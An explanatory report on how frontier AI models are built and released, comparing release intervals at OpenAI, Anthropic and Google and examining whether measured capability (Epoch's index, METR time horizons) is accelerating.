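# How fast AI capabilities improve, and whether new generations will keep arriving every 8 to 12 months

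## How a frontier model is made and what can set its release date

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make most of these models and sell access to them under version numbers. A generation is a release with a new whole number, such as GPT-6 after GPT-5. A point release is an update within a generation, such as GPT-5.5 after GPT-5.4. Whether new generations will keep arriving every 8 to 12 months depends partly on how companies make the models, because every step takes time and only some steps must be repeated for the next version.

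A company builds or rents a cluster of chips, trains a general model on a vast body of text and other data, trains that model further on tasks, tests it and releases it. These steps come in a fixed order, but the leading companies publish little about how long they take. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, gives a much fuller account of how the team made six open models, including its failures. The largest model competes with strong open models of its size but trails them on expert-level science, so its timings are a better guide to the order of the work than to the scale of the work at OpenAI.

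### The cluster and pretraining

A cluster consists of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once, wired together to work on a single job. OpenAI used more than 100,000 of them at its Stargate site in Texas to train GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A run that needs a new cluster cannot start before the cluster opens, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures the inputs to AI, believes that with some engineering effort a developer can add newly bought chips in the middle of a run.

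The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a text. Tokens are words or pieces of words. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the result a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet adapted to a particular use. The K2 Team's flagship has about 376 billion parameters, uses about 23.6 billion of them for each token, and processed 15.1 trillion tokens during pretraining, which accounts for most of the computing work.

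Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per active parameter per token, which puts the K2 flagship's pretraining at about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10²³ FLOP as typical for a model with one billion parameters. EU law places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

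Pretraining can fall behind schedule. The K2 Team found that the training loss, a measure of prediction error, sometimes jumped with almost no warning. Engineers then had to return to a saved state and repeat the work. Besides routine restarts, the team rolled its flagship model further back 40 times. Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Most replays from the nearest saved state failed at the same point, and the run got past it only after the team went back to step 196,000. A little later, the run resumed more than forty times from one saved state before engineers went back further. Even the deepest rollback discarded only 4,217 steps, about 2% of that phase.

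Many developers now add a stage called mid-training. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA write in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) that frontier models now include this stage. The training objective stays the same, but the data become more specialised, with long documents, code and records of software agents at work. According to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), mid-training is usually shorter than pretraining but longer than the fine-tuning that follows. For the K2 flagship, it used 1.9 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the pretraining amount, and increased the amount of text the model can handle at once from roughly 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

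### Reinforcement learning, testing and release

Post-training turns the base model into a product. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on worked examples of good behaviour. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to favour the kinds of attempts that scored well. The K2 Team ran RL five times from the same starting point, once each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. It merged the five models into one, which took a few minutes, and then fine-tuned the merged model to fix its remaining weaknesses.

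All of that took 13.3 days of running time, 4.7 for RL and 8.6 for fine-tuning. The calendar time was longer, because this total excludes the time between runs, when the team prepared data, ran trial experiments and waited in the queue for a shared cluster.

Before pretraining, the developer decides roughly how many tokens to use, so this stage has a planned end. Post-training doesn't, because developers typically alternate between post-training and tests until the results meet their specifications, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The release date is then largely a choice, since a company can ship the model it has or train for another month and ship a better one.

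Many of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way so that people can compare models. Companies also test for danger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes evaluations that the company ran before release, some of them under its own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's public announcement. Work on safeguards can lengthen this gap. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model.

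EU law requires companies to publish summaries of their models' training data, which provide further evidence about this last stretch before release. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives May 2026 as the end of the web crawl and 6 August as the date of the latest data, four weeks before launch, so some training on new material may have happened in the final month. For GPT-5.5, released in April, the crawl ended in December 2025 and the latest data came from February, according to the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026). The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) gives August 2025 for both, ahead of a December release.

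The newest crawled web text was three to five months old when each model came out. Pretraining may have started before that text was crawled, since a developer can change the data partway through. The K2 Team, for example, switched to a new data mixture after 210,000 of its 450,000 training steps.

### What a new version requires

Each stage starts from the saved result of the previous one, and a company can return to any saved result and train a different version from it. A new base model needs pretraining and every later stage, plus a new cluster if the planned run is too big for the old one. An improved version of an existing model can start from the same base and needs only further post-training, perhaps some mid-training, and new tests. One large training run can therefore yield several products, which spreads its cost.

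OpenAI evidently plans to use Astra this way. It refers to large RL runs for "future versions of Astra", and its training summary for the model also covers all later releases in the same "lifecycle". That word has a legal meaning. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pretraining run, and it still counts as the same model whatever the same company does to it afterwards, as PPC Land explains.

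Version numbers follow this logic only loosely. GPT-5.5 is named as a point release, but three weeks before its launch OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as "a new base, as a new pre-train" (quoted in *GPT 6*, a LifeArchitect page of news and statements). OpenAI states in its EU filings for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Astra that each model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one. Under the Commission's definition, this would mean that the three models, released less than nine months apart, each came from a separate pretraining run.

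The filings alone are weak evidence for that. OpenAI doesn't say in them when or how often it pretrained. It is also often unclear which models a filing covers. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin makes this complaint in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), having found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for its sibling GPT-5.6 Sol. The European Commission does let several versions share a summary under certain conditions. Brockman's remark makes the case for GPT-5.5 fairly solid, but the filing is the only evidence for GPT-5.2.

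Anthropic's naming departs from the pattern in the other direction. Claude Opus 5 has a new whole number, but Anthropic calls it an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8 and rates it no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on sale. The *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Opus 5 lists "Not applicable" under model dependencies, which is consistent with a new base model but doesn't prove that Opus 5 has one.

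Companies may also choose a model's name late. According to a press report reproduced in *GPT 6*, OpenAI was already testing Astra but hadn't decided whether to call it GPT-6 or something like GPT-5.7. If OpenAI had chosen the lower number, the gap between its generations would have been months longer without any change to the model.

### Effective compute, and how long a run can usefully last

How good a model becomes depends only partly on training compute. Researchers keep finding better designs, data mixtures and training methods, which let developers reach the same result with fewer operations. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress.

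Suppose a company trains a new model with four times the FLOP of its last one, using algorithms that need half as much compute to reach the same score. The new model has 4 × 2 = 8 times the effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) applies the same method to the whole stock of computing hardware, multiplying compute per dollar, dollars spent and algorithmic efficiency. Researchers can count FLOP, but they have to estimate the algorithmic factor, and their estimate depends on which capability they hold fixed.

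A trained model also uses compute when it runs, including for long reasoning before it answers. This is called inference compute. Giving a model more of it often raises its benchmark scores without new training, so a score means little unless readers know how much the model used.

Effective compute also helps explain why nobody trains a single model for years. If a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and must commit to chips and methods when the training run begins, starting later allows better chips and methods but leaves less time to train. If chips and methods together improve by a factor of *g* each year, effective compute peaks when the run lasts 1/ln(*g*) years. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35-fold, so *g* is 4.05 and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Uncertainty about these assumptions gives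 a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

This model's weak point is its assumption that a developer commits to its chips and methods on day one. If the developer can swap in better chips during the run, only the methods become outdated, and the same formula gives a limit of about 11 months. Epoch AI still includes hardware in the calculation because a company that buys chips today gives up the chance to buy better ones later. When Epoch AI made the estimate, it expected the longest runs to reach the limit only around 2027, which implies that they were still somewhat shorter.

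These figures limit the length of one run, but they don't determine the time between releases or imply that it will be 8 to 12 months. A company with enough chips can start its next pretraining run while the previous model is still in post-training, so the time between releases can be shorter than the time it takes to make a model.

### Three different rates

The claim that a new generation arrives every 8 to 12 months can mean three things. One is that companies release new models that often. The release interval measures this as the time between two releases of a stated kind. It depends on whether one counts only whole-number versions or point releases too, and on whether one counts releases from one company or the whole field. Marketing and safety testing also affect it.

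Measuring how fast capability rises requires benchmarks applied in the same way to old and new models, because release dates don't show how much a model improved. Claude Opus 5 was a new generation, but by Anthropic's own account it did not improve on the best model the company already sold. Capability also rises between releases when a company trains a stronger model and keeps it in testing, but the public record doesn't show that gain until the model launches.

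The main inputs to capability are training compute and algorithmic progress. They can grow quickly while capability grows slowly, if each further gain requires more of them than the last. They can also go unused, as in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI held back large RL runs planned for later versions of Astra until it had secured the environment in which they would run.

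## How long release cycles have been

Google's release dates fit the common rule of thumb that a new generation of AI models arrives every 8 to 12 months, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's do not.

Most dates in the table below come from a database that Epoch AI keeps for its capability rankings. The date for GPT-6 Astra comes from Mint's *Was this really a watershed week in the history of AI?*, and the date for Claude Opus 5 comes from *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The date for Gemini 4 comes from the developer site TecAdmin (2026), which compiles dates from the companies' announcements. The date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is March 2025, when Google opened an experimental version to the public.

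| Company | Generation | Release | Months since the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 28.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 12.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 14.7 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 14.1 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | |
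| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 7.8 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 10.8 |

The median of these six gaps is 13.5 months. Six gaps are too few to establish a regular cycle, and the length of each depends on which release is counted as the start of a generation.

If only whole version numbers count as generations, Gemini 2.5 belongs to the Gemini 2 generation, which began in December 2024. Google then took about 11 months to reach Gemini 3 and another 11 to reach Gemini 4, so the rule of thumb of 8 to 12 months still fits. The second gap ends with Argon, the first Gemini 4 model. It grows to almost 12 months if measured to Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google calls its most capable reasoning model and which became generally available on 10 November.

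Before Opus 5, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, from a more expensive line, on 9 June 2026. That was 12.6 months after Opus 4, which is closer to the 8-to-12-month range but still outside it. Fortune (2024) put the launch of Claude 3 in March, so the date is slightly uncertain, but a few days make no difference here.

In the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI released GPT-4o, followed by o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* describes GPT-4o as the foundation for those reasoning models. If OpenAI had called o1 GPT-5 in December 2024, the gap would have been 21 months.

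A customer who buys from all three companies sees new numbered models far more often than the table suggests. GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 and Gemini 4 came out within 14 months, an average of 86 days apart.

### Releases within a generation

Point releases arrive much faster. The next table covers OpenAI's main numbered line and Anthropic's Opus and Fable lines, but not smaller versions such as GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.3 Codex is a coding model. The date for GPT-5.6 comes from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026).

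| OpenAI | Release | Days since previous | Anthropic | Release | Days since previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | | Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 98 | Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 28 | Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 70 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 56 | Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 28 | Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 12 |
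| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 49 | Opus 5 | 24 Jul 2026 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 Jul 2026 | 77 | Fable 5.1 | 1 Sep 2026 | 39 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | 56 | Opus 5.5 | 22 Sep 2026 | 21 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 Nov 2026 | 75 | Fable 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | 48 |

The median gap between releases is 56 days for OpenAI and about 44 for Anthropic. In 2026, OpenAI's average wait rose from 44 days for the three releases in the first half of the year to 69 for the three since, while Anthropic's fell from 49 days to 38. OpenAI's last wait would have been shorter if it hadn't shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October.

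If a generation means a new pretraining run, OpenAI's cycle may be about 4.4 months. OpenAI's EU filings suggest that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each had their own run, and each was released 133 days after the one before. The evidence for GPT-5.2 is thin, so the first gap is less certain, but the second alone is well below 8 months. GPT-5.5 was a point release, but according to Brockman it completed two years of research.

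### Counts that show acceleration, and counts that don't

Sullivan (2026), in an analysis for the magazine *Fast Company*, counted eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI between January and 22 September 2026. Anthropic released one every 46 days in the first half of the year and one every 26 days in the second. OpenAI released one every 46 days in the first half and one every 51 in the second. The time between wholly new flagships changed little at either company.

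The second-half figures cover only twelve weeks, or about three launches from Anthropic and two from OpenAI at those rates, so delaying one model by a few weeks would change the result. Anthropic also didn't keep up the faster pace. The next model in its top two lines, Fable 5.2, came 48 days after Opus 5.5.

Longer counts show more clearly that releases have become more frequent. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) dates 67 flagship releases from seven companies between March 2023 and July 2026. The average gap between one release and the next, from any of the seven, fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. Between Anthropic's releases, the average gap fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35 over the same periods.

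Other companies didn't follow this pattern. Segreto found that the gap between Google's releases widened in 2026. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) likewise found acceleration at two companies and none at three others. Segreto's count has at least one questionable omission. He writes that Meta had released no frontier language model since April 2025, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark in April 2026, with a score close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

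The fall from 38 days to 8 also exaggerates the change at any one company, as Segreto points out. When several companies release models independently, their rates add. If company *i* releases a model every *Tᵢ* days, the industry releases one every *T* days, where 1/*T* = Σ 1/*Tᵢ*. Seven companies that each release a model every 56 days together produce one every 8 days. If an eighth joins at the same pace, the gap falls to 7 days, even though each company still takes 56 days between releases.

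The gap between releases depends heavily on which models are counted. By 新智元's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a flagship every 19 days up to 22 September. Ten Chinese companies released at least 28 more in the same period, and including them shortens the gap to about 6 days. The investor Tunguz uses an even wider count in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* and finds two new models every three days.

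The length of a release cycle also depends on which models count as flagships. For Anthropic, Segreto gives a figure of 29 days for 2026, and Sullivan gives 46 days for the first half of the year. The two periods are almost the same, so Segreto must have counted models that Sullivan left out. Much of the difficulty is in deciding how to count cheaper versions. OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 on one day, and Segreto counts them as one release. Under the same rule, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna would count as a separate release from Astra, because they came out 19 days later. According to Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models*, OpenAI trained them with methods similar to Astra's and sells them for much less. Similarly, Google released four Gemini 4 models in 36 days.

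A model's release date can depend on whether one counts from the limited preview or from general release. GPT-5.6 went to a small group of partners on 26 June, under a voluntary White House review, and to everyone else on 9 July, according to the newsletter codingwithroby. The choice of date therefore determines which half of the year GPT-5.6 is counted in.

Segreto also cautions against extending these trends into the future, arguing that part of the recent fall in release intervals came from a change companies can make only once. They stopped saving improvements for an annual flagship and began to sell them as point releases. A further halving would need a new cause, such as faster training or automated research. For this reason, he doubts his own extrapolation, in which the industry reaches one flagship a day around 2029 or 2030.

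### How long a model keeps the lead

Counting only models that take first place avoids some of these problems, because a cheaper or minor version doesn't count unless it beats every earlier model. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model, though only the differences between scores are meaningful.

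GPT-4 held first place on the index for 352 days, from its release until Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Seventeen more models took the lead between then and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The second-longest lead was o1's, at 98 days. Of the 168 models in the index released since the start of 2023, only 18, including GPT-4, held first place during the period Epoch AI studied.

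The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests two explanations for this result. The first is that GPT-4 was unusually far ahead at release, so rivals needed a long time to catch up. The second is that competition has become much fiercer, and new leaders now arrive sooner but improve on the previous leader by less than GPT-4 and the first reasoning models did.

The best model can hold its lead for less time even if progress hasn't sped up. If one company improves its model by a fixed amount each year and releases it every January, its model leads for a year. If three equally good rivals release theirs in April, July and October, each model leads for three months, even though no company is improving faster.

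Companies also take the lead from their own models, as OpenAI did when o1 overtook o1-mini. GPT-5's lead ended after 61 days, when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, a more expensive version that scored 150.5 to GPT-5's 150.0. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-5 alone runs from about 147 to 156, so the half-point difference is almost no evidence that GPT-5 Pro is more capable. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new lead, and notes that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

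The top model in Epoch AI's ranking can change without a new release, because Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks and models. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead with a score of 161, one point above GPT-5.5 Pro. In Epoch AI's later figures, GPT-5.5 Pro led again, 161.3 to 161.0.

The lead has also changed quickly on a separate index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models. Claude Fable 5.1 led on 4 September, with GPT-6 Astra second (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. So the lead passed from Anthropic to Google and back in less than three months.

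### Why companies release when they do

A company can hold back a finished model, so the release date depends partly on business considerations, such as what rivals do. In the first week of September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on Tuesday, Meta and Google updated their models on Wednesday, and OpenAI released Astra on Thursday. Ahmed Abbasi, a business professor at the University of Notre Dame, told CNBC that developers are competing for a share of customers' budgets and want to show that they innovate at least as fast as others. His comment appears in IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese summary of the CNBC report. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed part of the rush to everyone having come back from their summer holidays.

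Releases formed similar clusters later in the year. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models within hours of each other on 22 September. In November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships within nine days. Companies may be timing their releases against each other, but the industry produces a flagship about every six days, so some will fall close together by chance.

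The case for price as a motive is stronger, because it shows in the products themselves. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, customers with rising AI bills were moving to cheaper Chinese models, and American companies released cheaper models to keep them. Anthropic promoted Opus 5 as costing half as much as Fable 5. Two months later it released Opus 5.5, which Engadget reported cost a fifth less per token than Opus 5. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* adds that businesses had realised they didn't need the most advanced model for most tasks. A company competing on price has a reason to release models that are no more capable than its best one, and these still raise the count of releases.

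Customers also switch quickly. Cawley (2026) reported in *Teams are moving to new models* that, in data from Vercel, which hosts web applications, models had a half-life of six weeks and most AI traffic went to models less than two months old. This is compatible with Tunguz's figure that 84% of the tokens processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, don't go to state-of-the-art models, because a new model can be a cheap one.

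If customers will leave within weeks, a company that holds back an improvement for a large annual release risks losing revenue while it waits. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, saw the short wait for GPT-5.5 as a sign of how hard companies were competing for business customers. OpenAI had particular reason to care about revenue. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) cites reporting that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had privately questioned whether the company could pay for future computing contracts if revenue growth didn't speed up.

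Frequent releases create work for customers. Zhen Lu, who runs the AI company Runpod, told CNBC that "model fatigue" had become a real problem and that managers were spending time and money comparing models' prices and abilities. Customers must also switch models when a company withdraws an old one. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release, which is a much slower cycle than the one for point releases.

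Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at Gartner, told Sullivan that AI companies time releases to protect market share, win business customers or shape investors' expectations. Harrison Rolfes of the data company PitchBook said that before a share offering, OpenAI and Anthropic each had to prove that their spending could produce improvements repeatedly. Anthropic has since listed on the Nasdaq and ended its first day with a market value above $1.27 trillion, according to *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀”*, an article on the Chinese business site 钛媒体. The article also argues that releases have become a performance target in their own right, which it calls "release inflation". These are outsiders' judgements, and neither company has said that it scheduled a model around a share offering.

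Sullivan also considers whether AI is speeding up the research itself, as both companies claim. Arnal Dayaratna of the research firm IDC doubts that this explains the releases. He attributes any acceleration to a better understanding of what the market wants and to pressure from developers of open models.

### Release frequency and capability

Suppose a company's models improve by 12 ECI points a year. It could release one model a year that is 12 points better than the last, or one a month that is 1 point better. Monthly releases would mean twelve times as many models but the same progress over the year. Customers would get improvements sooner, and outsiders could follow the progress more closely because less of it would stay hidden between releases.

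Real releases are much less even than that. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.1 slightly below GPT-5. GPT-5.2 came four weeks later and scored 3.9 points higher than GPT-5.1. GPT-5.4 also came four weeks after its predecessor, but scored only 0.4 points higher. Some of these differences are too small to be reliable, but the gains over the two four-week gaps were clearly unequal.

Whole version numbers are no better a guide. Anthropic's score rose by about 15 points between Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.8 a year later, all within the same whole number. Moving to a new one with Fable 5 added less than 3 points. Anyone who tracked only generations would have misdated the gain and credited it to the wrong model.

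One remedy is to count only releases that bring a minimum improvement. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, had a timeline made that includes only models scoring at least 3 points above earlier ones on the Artificial Analysis index. In a post reproduced by the aggregator PulseAugur, he concluded that "meaningfully better AI releases are accelerating", especially from OpenAI and Anthropic. This is better evidence of progress than a plain count because it excludes models that are merely cheaper. But the result depends on the threshold and on what each model is compared with. If each model is compared with the company's previous one, three successive 2-point gains would not appear, but a single 6-point gain would.

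## How fast measured capability is rising

The most capable AI models began to improve nearly twice as fast in 2024, according to the two measures that cover the longest stretch of recent progress. The best score on the ECI has since risen by about 14 points a year, or 12 points roughly every ten months. The other measure, the time horizon from the research non-profit METR, has doubled about every four months. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Both measures depend on benchmarks, and AI agents at OpenAI and Google manage much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest.

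### How the index compares old and new models

A single benchmark can't track progress for long. At first every model fails it. Once the best models get almost everything right, the benchmark is saturated, and a better model can't score visibly higher. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* adds that nobody can forecast how 2027 models will score, because nobody has yet built benchmarks hard enough to challenge them.

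Epoch AI gets around this with a method based on the paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty at the same time. The chance that a model succeeds is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If *a* is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model four units above it 98%. A fifth unit adds only about one percentage point, which is why a saturated benchmark says so little about the best models.

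Epoch AI uses models tested on several benchmarks to compare models that have no benchmark in common. For example, if GPT-4 and o1 were both tested on an easy benchmark, and o1 and GPT-5 were both tested on a hard one, o1's two scores show how much harder the second benchmark is. Epoch AI can then use that difference to compare GPT-4 with GPT-5.

Epoch AI fixes the scale by arbitrarily setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. If the formula holds, a 12-point gain multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor whatever the starting score.

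So 12 points is a fair yardstick for benchmark results, but not for how useful a model is. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which each extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. If the task is to make scientific breakthroughs, for example, going from never succeeding to occasionally succeeding matters more than any later gain. Lewis accepts that benchmarks can roughly rank models, but thinks they can't show how much better one model is than another, or whether progress is speeding up.

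His objection applies to every claim of acceleration, because steady progress looks like acceleration on a scale where the same improvement earns more points near the top. The best evidence against this explanation is that METR's trend also steepened in 2024, even though METR built its scale in a quite different way.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people need for it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of software and reasoning tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. The time that people needed strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. The team then fitted a curve for each model, with the same shape as the one behind the ECI:

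*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The model may need only minutes to do them, and its horizon doesn't measure how long it can work unsupervised.

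The time horizon is much shorter at a higher success rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of about 14 hours at a 50% success rate but only about one hour at 80%.

All these estimates are rough. In the METR data that Epoch AI used, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 289 minutes, with a range from 109 to 1,225. In January 2026, METR published a new version, Time Horizon 1.1, which added more long tasks and removed some flawed ones. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 137 minutes to 214 in the new version, although the model hadn't changed.

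The human times are uncertain too. METR treats them as exact, but some come from only a few attempts, and METR had to estimate the times for tasks where nobody succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong forum post. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

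The doubling time holds up well because, even if every horizon is twice too long, each is still the same multiple of the one before. An error that grew with task length would distort the doubling time more. For instance, METR may have had stronger people on the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look too short and hide some of the growth. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the data.

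METR's curve also assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take a human about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

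In the data Epoch AI used, the best models were in this easy stretch from March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of 5 minutes, until December 2024, when o1 reached 39 minutes. If Fithian is right, the doublings before o1 took less real improvement than the later ones, and the speed-up is larger than it appears from the horizons alone.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests four measures for a change of pace. Two are the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

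The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, meaning constant progress. The second was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, and the third was a line that could bend once. The other five keep getting steeper, ranging from a gentle logarithmic bend to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on later data. It fitted each curve to the early part of the record, which ended in June 2024 for the ECI, and measured the error in its predictions for the next six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the test. It also removed observations to see whether a different curve would perform best.

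The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023. Across these three measures, fitting one trend line to reasoning models and another to all other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

WeirdML scores showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted them best. Epoch AI suggests this is because companies haven't aimed their RL at tasks like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results for models from before the reasoning era, so it could easily have missed a change.

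If the explanation about RL is right, the speed-up may be narrower than the three positive results imply. Those results come mostly from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and companies have worked hardest to improve. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without a checkable answer.

More frequent releases could also have made progress appear to speed up. If a company improves its models by 12 points a year and releases one a year, its best public score is on average 6 points behind its best internal score. Switching to monthly releases cuts the average lag to half a point, so the public score rises by an extra 5.5 points during the switch, even though research is no faster.

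Epoch AI adjusted for how often models are released by drawing a straight line from each record-setting model to the next and reading off a value for every day. Annual and monthly releases then produce the same line. Because each day counts once, a month with five record-setting models doesn't get five times the weight of a month with one. Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions in three repeat analyses: one using only record-setting releases, one using only the main numbered releases, and one holding scores flat between records.

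They could not settle on a precise growth rate, because several of the steepening curves also predicted well on each measure taken alone. This matters for the length of future cycles, because a 12-point gain will keep taking the same time if progress follows a straight line, but will take less and less time if it follows a steepening curve.

### The trend on the index

Epoch AI has published two descriptions of the ECI trend, which look different but lead to almost the same current rate.

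| | Data to December 2025 | Data to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the lines separate | Before and after April 2024 | Non-reasoning and reasoning models |
| Slower rate, points a year | 8.3 | 6 |
| Faster rate, points a year | 15.5 | 14 |
| 12 points at the slower rate | 17 months | 24 months |
| 12 points at the faster rate | 9 months | 10 months |

Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the scores of 17 record-setting models, using data to December 2025. The best fit puts the bend at 8 April 2024, but the data are compatible with any date from March 2023 to August 2024. The faster rate after the bend could be anywhere from 13 to 18 points a year, or 12 points every 8 to 11 months.

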